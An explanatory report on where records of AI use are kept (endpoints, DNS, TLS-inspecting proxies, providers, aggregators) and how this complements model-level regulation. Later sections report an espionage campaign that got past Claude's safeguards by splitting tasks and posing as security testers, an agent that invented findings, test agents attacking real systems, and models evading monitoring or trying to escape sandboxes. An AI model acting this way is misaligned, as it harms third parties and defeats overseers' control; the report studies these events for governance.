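# Monitoring AI Use on Networks and Devices as a Complement to Governing AI Models

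## Where the use of AI leaves a record

Monitoring the use of artificial intelligence (AI) means gathering information about who uses AI systems, where, with which tools and to what effect. Some AI rules instead apply to the model, the trained program at the core of a system, and set duties for its developer according to the computing power used in training or the results of tests of the model's abilities. A regulator could fully enforce such rules without knowing who uses the model or for what. Information about use exists because the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly run in distant data centres. A question typed on a laptop passes through equipment belonging to several parties before an answer comes back, and most of those parties can keep a record.

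Suppose that a claims handler at an insurance firm opens a chatbot in a web browser, pastes in a customer's claim and asks whether the firm should pay it. Anyone monitoring this might want to know four things:

1. that somebody used AI;
2. which service it was, and who used it;
3. what the handler wrote and what the model replied;
4. what the handler, or the software, did as a result.

A record can settle one of these and leave the others open, and settling a later one does not settle those before it. The firm's claims system shows that the handler refused the claim, whether or not anyone knows that a chatbot was involved. An auditor could read the whole conversation and still not learn whether the handler took the advice.

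### The path of a request

The request starts on an endpoint, the security industry's term for a device on which a person or program works, such as a laptop, phone or server. The browser adds the visit to its history, and the operating system keeps its own traces. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) sorts the traces an AI program can leave on a Windows machine into six layers, including installation records, settings and signs that the program has run. The user initially holds all these records. An employer that manages the laptop can also collect them by installing software, a practice known as endpoint monitoring. That software runs on the only part of the request's path where the handler's words are not yet encrypted.

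Before the browser can send anything to a site such as chatgpt.com, it needs the site's numerical address (an IP address). The Domain Name System, or DNS, translates the site's name into that address. A small program on the laptop sends the name to a server called a recursive resolver. If the resolver does not already have the answer in memory, it queries the internet's root servers, which refer it to the servers for .com, which refer it to the servers responsible for the name itself. *DNS Privacy Considerations* (Wicinski, 2021) explains that the resolver receives both the name and the address of the machine requesting it, so whoever runs the resolver can log which machine looked up which name. In an office, that is usually the employer. At home, it is usually the internet provider, unless someone has set the device to use a public service such as Google's. The record shows only that a machine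 looked up the name of an AI service, and browsers sometimes look up names for links that nobody clicks.

Once the browser has the address, it opens an encrypted connection using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the "s" in "https". Rescorla (2026), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, describes TLS as "designed to prevent eavesdropping, tampering, and message forgery". The two machines first agree on secret keys, and the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties its key to its name. From then on, an internet provider carrying the traffic can record which two addresses are communicating, when, and how much data passes between them, but it cannot read the claim. The browser's opening message has traditionally carried the server's name unencrypted. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, specifies a way to encrypt that name, though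 DNS lookups and addresses may still reveal the service.

Many firms route their staff's traffic through a proxy, a server that receives outgoing requests and passes them on. The simpler kind of proxy checks each request's destination against a list of known AI services. Microsoft, which sells such a product, says this records which application each user opened and how often. It calls this "Shadow AI discovery", since "shadow AI" is a common name for AI that people use inside an organisation without its approval or knowledge.

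The same proxy can also decrypt the traffic. The firm installs its own certificate on every laptop so that browsers accept the proxy in place of the AI service. Microsoft's tutorial for administrators, *Enable TLS inspection*, begins with creating that certificate. The proxy then has one encrypted connection to the laptop and another to the AI service, and the text is readable in between. Schneier on Security's *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection* (2019) excerpts guidance in which the US National Security Agency describes the sequence as decryption, inspection and re-encryption. For eleven named AI applications, Microsoft's version can store the prompt itself with the user's name, the time and the destination, up to 65 kilobytes per event, or roughly ten thousand words of English. The employer holds that record. A firm that uses only the catalogue can answer just the first two questions on the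 list, while one that also stores prompts can answer half of the third, because it has what the handler wrote but not what the model replied.

Requests made on a chatbot's website go directly to the company that runs it. Other requests go through an aggregator or relay, a service that passes them on to the model provider under its own name. OpenRouter, a large aggregator, stores some facts about every request, such as how long it took and how many tokens it contained (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text). It does not ordinarily store prompts unless the customer opts in, with exceptions for suspected child abuse material and for models whose terms require retention to prevent abuse. It offers a one per cent discount for one kind of opt-in. Each provider on OpenRouter applies its own logging rules, so a provider may hold the text of a request when only the aggregator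 can identify who sent it.

The provider has to decrypt the request before the model can process it, and may have another company do this. For example, when a request goes to one of OpenAI's regional addresses in the United States or Europe, Cloudflare, a firm that carries traffic for many websites, decrypts it within that region. The provider then runs the model and sends the answer back along the same path, and it can keep both the request and the answer.

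How long it keeps them depends on the contract. For customers who connect their own software to its models, OpenAI by default keeps logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. It keeps them longer if the law requires it or if this is necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Approved customers can have their content left out of these logs under an arrangement OpenAI calls Zero Data Retention. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, similarly promises in *How long do you store my organization's data?* to delete data within 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep the data, it needs the data to enforce its usage policy, or it has agreed different terms with the customer. OpenAI also lets firms on its enterprise plans download logs of their staff's use, which stay available for 30 days. The firm cannot get logs this way if the claims handler used a private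 account.

AI providers often rely on a cloud company. If that company only rents out machines, its business records show who rented how much computing and for how long. If it sells access to the model itself, it handles customers' requests in the provider's place. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this through Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes traffic that the company retains for up to 30 days and does not share with the models' developers. AWS may therefore know more than a developer does about how the developer's model is used. Some developers nonetheless allow access to their models only if AWS staff review how customers use them. Customers can also keep a separate log of full requests and responses in their own accounts, but this logging is off by default.

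The state usually owns none of these stages outside its own offices. It obtains records from the parties that do, either by legal demand or because the law requires them to report. The clearest example is child sexual abuse material. OpenAI says the law requires it and other leading developers to report such material when they find it, and that it keeps flagged images for this purpose even when a customer has Zero Data Retention.

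No party between the laptop and the data centre learns what happened to the claim. If a record of the outcome exists, it is in the insurance firm's files.

### Other routes to a model

The claims handler could also have reached a model without opening a chatbot. Firms often build models into their own software through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that lets one program use the services of another. The firm's claims system might send every new claim to a model overnight, without a browser or a person at a keyboard. The request still involves a name lookup and a TLS connection, but it comes from a server and carries a secret key that identifies the firm's account. The provider's log then shows which customer sent the claim, but often not which employee, if any, prompted the request.

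The same split occurs in consumer products. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of Duolingo Max, a language-learning application built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The maker of the application receives its users' data. The company hosting the model also processes that data, but users and application makers often expect it to respect their privacy. For this route, different companies may hold the records of which service was used and who used it.

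An AI agent is software in which a language model, working in a loop, chooses actions that tools then carry out. Canale and Soulis, who built a program to detect agents on company laptops, use a practical test. Software counts as an agent if it reaches a model, remote or local; runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a browser, access to files, or a shell (a program that executes typed commands). If the handler had given an agent the whole backlog of claims, a single instruction might have produced dozens of requests. The agent sends the model a list of files, the model returns a command to open one, the agent runs the command and sends back the contents, and the exchange continues until the model indicates that the task is finished.

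This changes where to look for the answer to the fourth question. A chatbot produces text that a person must then act on, whereas an agent on a laptop acts there itself, under the user's own permissions, and leaves traces such as changed files, started programs and sent messages. The provider's log can contain a good deal, including the commands the model chose and any results the agent returned, but it records what the agent reported rather than the changes themselves.

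Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can leave records in several places. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the program runs on the user's machine, sends prompts to the model over TLS, and by default keeps readable transcripts of its sessions on the machine for 30 days. Even when the user reaches the model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, Claude Code by default sends Anthropic the name of a site before fetching a page from it, to check the site against a list of unsafe ones. If the user starts Claude Code from the web, it runs on virtual machines that Anthropic manages. Most of the evidence is then on those machines, and an employer that monitors only its laptops would see little more than an open browser tab.

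Many agents also call external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for exchanging requests and results. When the tool runs on a remote server, Microsoft's proxy can log each call, including what the agent sent and what it got back. The proxy cannot log calls to a tool on the same device, because they do not cross the network.

A prompt takes the shortest route when the model is local, meaning that it runs on the user's own hardware. Some developers publish their models' parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them without the developer's involvement. With a program such as Ollama, the claims handler could load one onto the laptop and put the same question to it. The prompt would pass between programs inside the machine. The laptop would not look up the name of an AI service or open a connection that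 a proxy could inspect, and no provider would keep a log. Evidence would remain on the device, and perhaps in a network record of the model's download.

An open-weight model can run on a rented server or locally, on the user's own hardware, and the difference matters for monitoring. On a rented server, the host still receives the requests. Stein and colleagues point out that when people run these models on their own hardware, the hosts become many and small, and information about use becomes hard to collect at scale.

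Users can switch routes. Canale and Soulis note that in most agents, changing a single setting redirects traffic from a provider to an aggregator, a relay or a model on the same machine. The agent works as before, but someone else, or only the user, now holds the record of its work.

### Where oversight should look

There are four competing views on what to do with these records. The first is to govern the model instead, because regulators can identify its developer, and the developer can test for dangerous abilities before anyone uses them. The second is to observe use. Stein and colleagues want governments to gather information on use, incidents and effects after release, because earlier tests cannot fully predict what happens once people depend on a system. The third is to leave monitoring to organisations, each on its own networks and devices, because an insurance firm, for example, has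 to protect its customers' claims whatever the state decides. The fourth is that all such monitoring needs strict limits, because a log made to catch a careless claims handler also records what everyone else in the office typed.

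## The case for governing the model

Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have all taken the first of these views, and their AI rules mainly target the model or the company that trains it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use the term "model-level governance" in *Position* for measures based on what a model can do. They doubt that this approach is enough by itself but expect it to remain important, and their explanation of why it became established is fair.

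Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes so much computing power that only a few companies do it. An official who wants to know what these models can do needs to approach only those companies, whereas finding out how insurers use AI would mean approaching every insurer.

The official's findings there also apply widely. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that training establishes a model's capabilities and that every system built on the model inherits them. One of its examples is sexual imagery of children. A model's ability to produce it depends on the training data and on later safety training, and if the model can produce it, people may do so wherever the model is available. A developer that removes the ability before release removes it from every product built on the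 model, including those whose makers would not have thought to check for it.

Rules on use tend to be enforced only after someone has misused AI. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the European Union. Prohibitions there address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". A developer, by contrast, can test a model while it is still on the developer's own machines.

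The only chance to govern an open-weight model may be before its release. Once the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot recall or repair those copies.

Testing a model also requires no information about its users, because the testers write their own prompts. They can find out whether a model can help build a weapon without reading a claims handler's conversations or a customer's file.

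### Testing for a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a particular harm. Testers write down how someone could cause it and look for the steps at which most people would now fail for lack of skill. In a cyberattack, one such step is finding an unknown flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. The testers then build harmless tasks that stand in for the step, such as having the model reach a hidden file in a copy of a company network on isolated machines. Because nobody can safely test the making of a biological weapon, testers may instead ask the model questions about laboratory problems that experts have already answered, or compare novices who plan a harmless procedure with the model's help against novices who plan it without.

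The next stage is elicitation, in which testers try to get the model's best performance. A model that refuses to help or lacks a tool it needs will score low, but a determined attacker might remove those obstacles. Testers therefore often use a version trained not to refuse, connect it to suitable tools, refine the instructions and allow many attempts. The number of attempts can matter a great deal. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 2 per cent of independent tries, and the attacker can tell at once which try worked. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 18 per cent for ten tries and 87 per cent for a hundred.

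The developer compares the result with a threshold it set beforehand, usually in a published safety framework. If the model reaches the threshold or comes too close to it, the framework calls for stronger safeguards or withholding the model. The safeguards may include tighter control over who can access the parameters, training that removes dangerous knowledge, and filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

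Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than its earlier models. It had not established that the model could seriously help somebody trying to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, but after testing it could no longer rule this out. The company made the model's parameters harder to steal and added automated filters that screen conversations for weapons content. The claim that nobody needs to watch users therefore needs qualifying, because although the testing used no customer data, the filters check what customers type.

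Testing is also not always harmless. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and two developers reported that agents under test had taken unauthorized action against real systems and people. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Defenders can reply that testing served its purpose, since the testers learned of this before customers did. But whether testing finds problems before anyone is harmed now depends on how well the testers isolate their machines.

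A more basic objection is that the science is young. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a federal framework proposed by OpenAI and finds that its main requirements, including outside audits and evaluations for severe risks, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Developers do run such evaluations, as the Anthropic case shows, but a law also needs an agreed method so that a regulator can compare one company's results with another's.

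### Counting operations

Because evaluations are expensive, regulators need a way to decide which models to evaluate. They usually choose a compute threshold, based on the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a standard language model, a common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

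The EU's AI Act sets its threshold between those two figures, at 10²⁵ training operations. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses a systemic risk, and the developer has further duties unless it successfully contests the presumption. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked that order, but California has since put the same threshold into law.

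A threshold of this kind has practical virtues. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, and a university laboratory can be sure that the rules do not concern it. The number is only a rough guide to danger, however. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviews several critics of compute thresholds. One of them, Hooker, argues that risk does not rise steadily with training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos identify four ways to get a highly capable model while staying under the line:

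- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists;
- reusing parts of existing models;
- expanding an existing model;
- spending more computing power when the model answers, rather than when it learns.

Ansari concludes that thresholds remain useful as a "pre-screen" to pick out models for closer examination, but cannot serve as a whole system of regulation. Most defenders of thresholds could accept that, since thresholds are supposed to be followed by evaluation.

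### The rules at the end of 2026

Some of the current regimes attach to a model and others to the company behind it. Several are voluntary or not yet law.

| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | What it attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | Models, with further duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the Act | Developers that sign it |
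| California, SB 53 | In force | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 | Six companies that signed it |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Frontier models, before internal or external use |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | The release of advanced models |
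| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | Developers of frontier models |

The EU has gone furthest in regulating AI models through binding law. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The code of practice sets out how to do this and also covers monitoring after release. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, not including the United States, and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. They also cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks repeated delays and political pressure have left the Act fragile. But Iradukunda, whom they also cite, argues that a developer that signs the code will tend to follow it everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and making a separate model for each market is costly.

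California relies more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a law that leaves companies to design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. It sets no score that a model must reach. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. According to *A view from DC*, published by the privacy association IAPP, all three states' laws require transparency and incident reports, protect whistleblowers, and cap total liability for incidents at between $1 million and $3 million. For companies of this size, bad publicity probably matters more than the fine.

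A June 2026 executive order gives the federal government early access to some AI models. The government can get access up to 30 days before a developer releases such a model to other trusted partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord in September, but it had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent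 board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Some who favour governing the model had already asked for binding rules. On 16 September, about two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate to call for mandatory government standards and compulsory, independent audits. They said the voluntary commitments that companies had made by then "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The Accord is also voluntary, so the same objection applies to it.

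The three proposals before Congress would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find a common structure in them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who does the testing and what a model must satisfy:

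- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet standards that the government sets. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models gain in capability. Emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost at once, but most other measures would wait 18 months.
- The MONITOR Act, despite its name, is a licensing scheme. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the checking.
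- The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

The original version of FRONTIER shows what such laws treat as an incident. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists theft of a model's parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Reports of these incidents would not cover an insurer that wrongly refused thousands of claims on a chatbot's advice.

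### When the testers miss something

Passing a test proves that a model can do something, but failing may only mean that the testers did not find the way to make it do so. Goemans and colleagues call this elicitation failure, and it becomes more worrying as outsiders find cheap ways to get more out of a model without retraining it. Defenders of governing the model have three main answers.

A tester can estimate what an actor with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, even though no tester can establish the most the model could ever do. In the exploit example, a test that simulates a lone criminal might allow ten tries, while one that simulates a state's hackers might allow many thousands. The developer then has to defend its choice of attacker and budget, and outsiders can dispute it. Goemans and colleagues support this standard but doubt that a developer can foresee everything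 others will try.

Developers can also bring in testers with knowledge they lack. Anthropic and OpenAI have run alignment tests on each other's models, and both have worked with government institutes in Britain and the United States. National security agencies could add classified knowledge that no private tester has.

The last answer is to test again after release. A developer can follow public leaderboards and code-sharing sites, and when somebody publishes a better way to run a model as an agent, repeat the evaluation with that method. This works well when the developer still serves the model and can add a filter or withdraw access the same day. With an open-weight model, a bad result comes too late for the developer to do either. Goemans and colleagues also suggest working with third parties to monitor how people use the models, and a developer that does so starts to depend on information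 about use.

Defenders can add that outsiders still need a good model to start from. Big Sleep, a Google system, was the first agent built on a language model to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that it used a model at or near the frontier, as did many other prominent demonstrations. Whoever controls access to the best models therefore keeps much control over what people can build with them. Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even if the best results still require the best model. The defence holds only while closed models stay ahead of open-weight ones.

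The case for governing the model depends on experts being able to judge most of a model's risk by examining the model. They can do so only if training determines most of what the model can do and harm depends mainly on those capabilities. Both conditions are plausible for biological weapons, because lack of skill is much of what now stops people from making them, and a model without the relevant knowledge cannot supply that skill. The claims handler is a much harder case, because one insurer may check the model's answers while another, using the same model, does not.

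## What use reveals that model evaluation cannot

Goemans and colleagues doubt that training still determines most of what a model can do, while Stein and colleagues doubt that harm depends mainly on capabilities, whatever their source. These objections are independent, and if either is right, a regulator who examines only models has incomplete information.

### Capability from outside the model

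Goemans and colleagues describe three kinds of what they call "non-model gains", improvements that come from neither the main training run nor the standard training after it.

Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model answers. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with only four billion parameters. Researchers had it write many candidate solutions to a problem, gave it several of these at a time to combine into a better one, and repeated this over several rounds. This method made it perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. The effect has limits, and o3-mini was not the best model of its day. But they also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

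Systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate instructions or a team of agents that divide up the work. Big Sleep, the Google system that found an unknown software flaw, connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. Goemans and colleagues concede that most products built on frontier models add no systems gain. The few that do tend to be cheap to build compared with training a model, and anyone can copy the method once somebody publishes it.

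Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer does not have. In a hypothetical case, a government connects a model to its list of undisclosed software flaws and gets a far more dangerous hacking tool than the developer tested. The evidence for the size of such gains is indirect and comes from earlier research, which found that specialised data can improve performance as much as increasing training compute a thousandfold would. Goemans and colleagues admit that the effect is hard to estimate and that few organisations hold such assets. Monitoring would not help much either, since an intelligence agency is unlikely to share its logs.

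Testing again after release can catch some of this, but testers do not know which combinations of model, tools and budget people have built. Monitoring use may reveal these combinations if they run through a party that keeps records.

### A hacking campaign in a provider's records

The best-documented case of this is an espionage campaign in autumn 2025, which Goemans and colleagues cite as an example of systems gain. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group built an attack system around Claude Code and used it to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

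The human operators chose the targets. Their system then split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and passed these to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and breaking in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs, so the group's main contribution was the system that coordinated the work.

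Anthropic, Claude's provider, detected the activity in mid-September because the attack went on for so long. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could work. Over the next ten days the company traced and banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. A test before release could have shown that Claude was able to exploit software flaws, but not that a particular group was using it against thirty organisations. Reading the prompts one at a time might not have shown this either, because the evidence lay in the pattern across many requests.

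The account comes from Anthropic alone, and its estimate of the AI's share of the work relies on request volumes and timing that outsiders cannot check. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so anyone who read only the agent's own reports would have overestimated the damage. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider would have had a record of the activity.

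Nor was the case a one-off. A later misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026 covers more than thirty groups that it tracks.

### Risk that arises in use

Stein and colleagues start with a different kind of harm, biased hiring. Recruiters use language models to screen job applications, and a model may rank applicants differently because of their names. An evaluator can find that bias by submitting identical CVs under different names, but the harm depends on how many employers use the model, whether recruiters follow its ranking, and whether rejected applicants can appeal. If most large employers in a city use the same model, an applicant it ranks low may be rejected by all of them without any single employer noticing anything unusual.

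People also find uses that no tester planned for. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft launched in 2016. Within a day, Twitter users had got it to post racist messages.

To follow harms like these, Stein and colleagues want governments to gather three kinds of information:

- **Model integration and usage:** which products contain a model, and which industries and places use it. The companies that host models usually have this, and surveys can supply some of it.
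- **Application usage:** how people use a particular product, as its logs, user feedback or field tests show.
- **Impacts and incidents:** what happens to people as a result, including near misses. This may come from incident reports, surveys of those affected or economic statistics.

In the insurance example, integration information would show that the firm's claims system uses a certain model. Application information would show that handlers paste in claims and usually accept the answer. Impact information would show that the firm wrongly refused some customers. Stein and colleagues care most about connecting the three. Suppose refusals rise at six insurers in the same spring, and all six adopted the same model that winter. An investigator who has both facts would know to examine the model, but not yet whether it caused the rise, since the insurers may also have changed their policies.

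Nobody can easily make that connection at present. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same three categories and finds a shortage of data in each. Researchers piece together integration data from surveys, voluntary reports and public registers. Anthropic and OpenAI have published anonymised usage statistics, but only at a high level. Incident databases depend on voluntary contributions and are not compatible with one another.

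Stein and colleagues use examples from other industries to argue that such monitoring can work, and the most instructive is medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines individual doctors' observations with data on whole populations. It can then add a warning to a drug's label or, in extreme cases, remove the drug from sale. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only a 26 per cent chance of including a case, but there will be hundreds of cases once the drug is sold to millions. Evaluators who run an AI model a few thousand times will miss rare failures for the same reason.

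The comparison with drug monitoring is weaker in other ways. A doctor who reports a side effect usually knows what the patient took, whereas a customer whose claim was refused may not know that a model was involved. A provider can change a model overnight, while a drug's composition stays the same. Prescriptions give the FDA some idea of how many people took a drug, and without a similar count for AI use, nobody can turn complaints into a rate. Monitoring AI use also has to deal with hackers who try to hide what they are doing.

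Medicine is also a poor precedent for monitoring use instead of testing models. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies must give the FDA detailed trial plans and results before a drug goes on sale. Monitoring afterwards catches what the trials missed. The quality of this monitoring varies, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that industry-funded studies can be poor.

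### Five questions

How much a usage record adds to an evaluation depends on the question. A health ministry that wants to know how many hospitals depend on a model, for example, cannot find out by testing it. The model's provider can count its own customers, but many of these will be software firms that sell to hospitals, perhaps through a cloud company. To count the hospitals, the ministry would have to combine the provider's records with those of the software firms and the hospitals. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) notes that the separation of data between organisations may limit such monitoring. Even a complete count would not show how much each hospital depends on the model. A hospital that uses it to draft letters could manage without it for a week, but one that uses it to sort emergency patients might not, and only the hospitals know how they use it.

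An evaluation may show whether a model tends to repeat confidential material, but not what data staff send to it. Finding out whether a nurse pasted in a patient's notes requires a record of the prompt. The hospital may have that record if she used its network or its account. Otherwise, the provider has it.

An agent's tools are harder to discover, and they matter because without them a model can only write text, and cannot, for example, delete a database. Evaluators know which tools they gave an agent, but not which ones its users have added since. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) draws on public sources to study 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026, all using the Model Context Protocol. It sorts them into tools that only read data, tools that analyse it, and tools that change things, for example by editing files, sending emails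 or making payments. Tools that change things rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use over the period.

"Use" here means downloads, and Stein had download figures for only 42,498 of the tools. A download does not prove that an agent called the tool, and the data leave out tools that companies write for themselves. The method is good for spotting trends early. For example, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared online in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own. But it cannot be used to find out which tools the agent on an insurance claims handler's laptop has, which requires checking the laptop or the agent's settings.

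Estimating how often a safeguard fails in practice requires both evaluations and usage records. Evaluators can attack a filter and measure its failure rate, say one harmful request in a thousand, but only usage records can show how many such requests people make. At that rate, if people made a thousand such requests a month, the filter would miss about one; if they made a million, it would miss about a thousand. Real attackers may also do better than the evaluators, as the group that posed as security testers did. But a provider's records do not label the failures, because a filter that wrongly lets a request through raises no alarm. The provider learns of the failure only if something else draws attention to the account. Few recorded failures may mean that the filter works, that nobody is trying to get past it, or that the provider is not looking hard enough. Stein and colleagues add that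 a duty to report misuse could give companies a reason to detect less of it.

This is one case of a wider problem with logs. Most are kept for billing, security or legal compliance, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines when these records can support judgements about a system's performance. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about organisations' usage data, which show logins and API calls but rarely how people fit a tool into their work, when they give up on it or whether it improves results.

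Usage records cannot reveal a dangerous capability that no one has used, because they contain only what people have tried. An evaluation might find such a capability.

### Use inside AI companies

Another gap is what Kwon and Casper call internal deployment, in which AI companies' staff use their most capable systems before, and sometimes instead of, customers. A public release produces signs that outsiders can observe, including user complaints, researchers' tests and press coverage. Internal use produces none of these, and no employer's network or internet provider's log would record it.

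Kwon and Casper argue that developers' use of their own models may be riskier than use by the public. Developers often work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. They may let a model read the company's private code, run programs on its servers or start training other models. Companies use these systems to build their next products, so choices that nobody outside can examine affect what the public later gets. At nuclear plants, by contrast, government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

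The law only partly addresses companies' internal use of AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require quarterly summaries of the risks from such use. Kwon and Casper object that companies need not hand over the underlying test results and that neither law provides for independent verification. A federal bill from 2025 would have let officials demand a company's code and model parameters, but officials would first have needed to know which company to ask.

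After an AI agent's attack in July 2026, the victim's own records showed what the agent had done, but identifying the model took information from its developer. The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's own security monitoring detected the attack and that the company reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face could not tell which model was responsible. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that, five days later, OpenAI said its own unreleased models had carried out the attack during a test.

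That incident was one of many. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had, for example, bypassed safeguards or tried to avoid monitoring. The total came from unnamed sources, and many of the cases were not yet public. The cases came from both internal tests and real use. Most were not known to have caused harm, and in some tests the companies were deliberately provoking the models. Even a low rate of such behaviour can produce many incidents when models are run often. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its isolated environment in 1.5 per cent of runs, though Anthropic had designed the tasks to be impossible to complete without escaping. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts.

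The gap between the models companies have and those they release seems to be widening. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who described internal models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Outsiders have seen some of what these models can do, but the companies choose which results to show. The most striking result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an Anthropic mathematician using an unreleased version of Claude.

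If developers do keep their best models to themselves, neither rules that apply on release nor monitoring of customers will reach the systems that matter most. A developer can log everything its own agents do, but it is difficult to get anyone independent access to those records. There have been two small attempts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how the research organisation METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks in March to attack part of the system that monitors its internal agents. The exercise found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the summer, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the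 analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

### What usage records miss

Usage records describe only what has already happened, and a company must decide whether to release a model before there is any public use to observe. If the model is open-weight, the company cannot undo the release. Observing customers could not have revealed that OpenAI's unreleased models would attack Hugging Face, because no customer had them. However, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) finds that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack.

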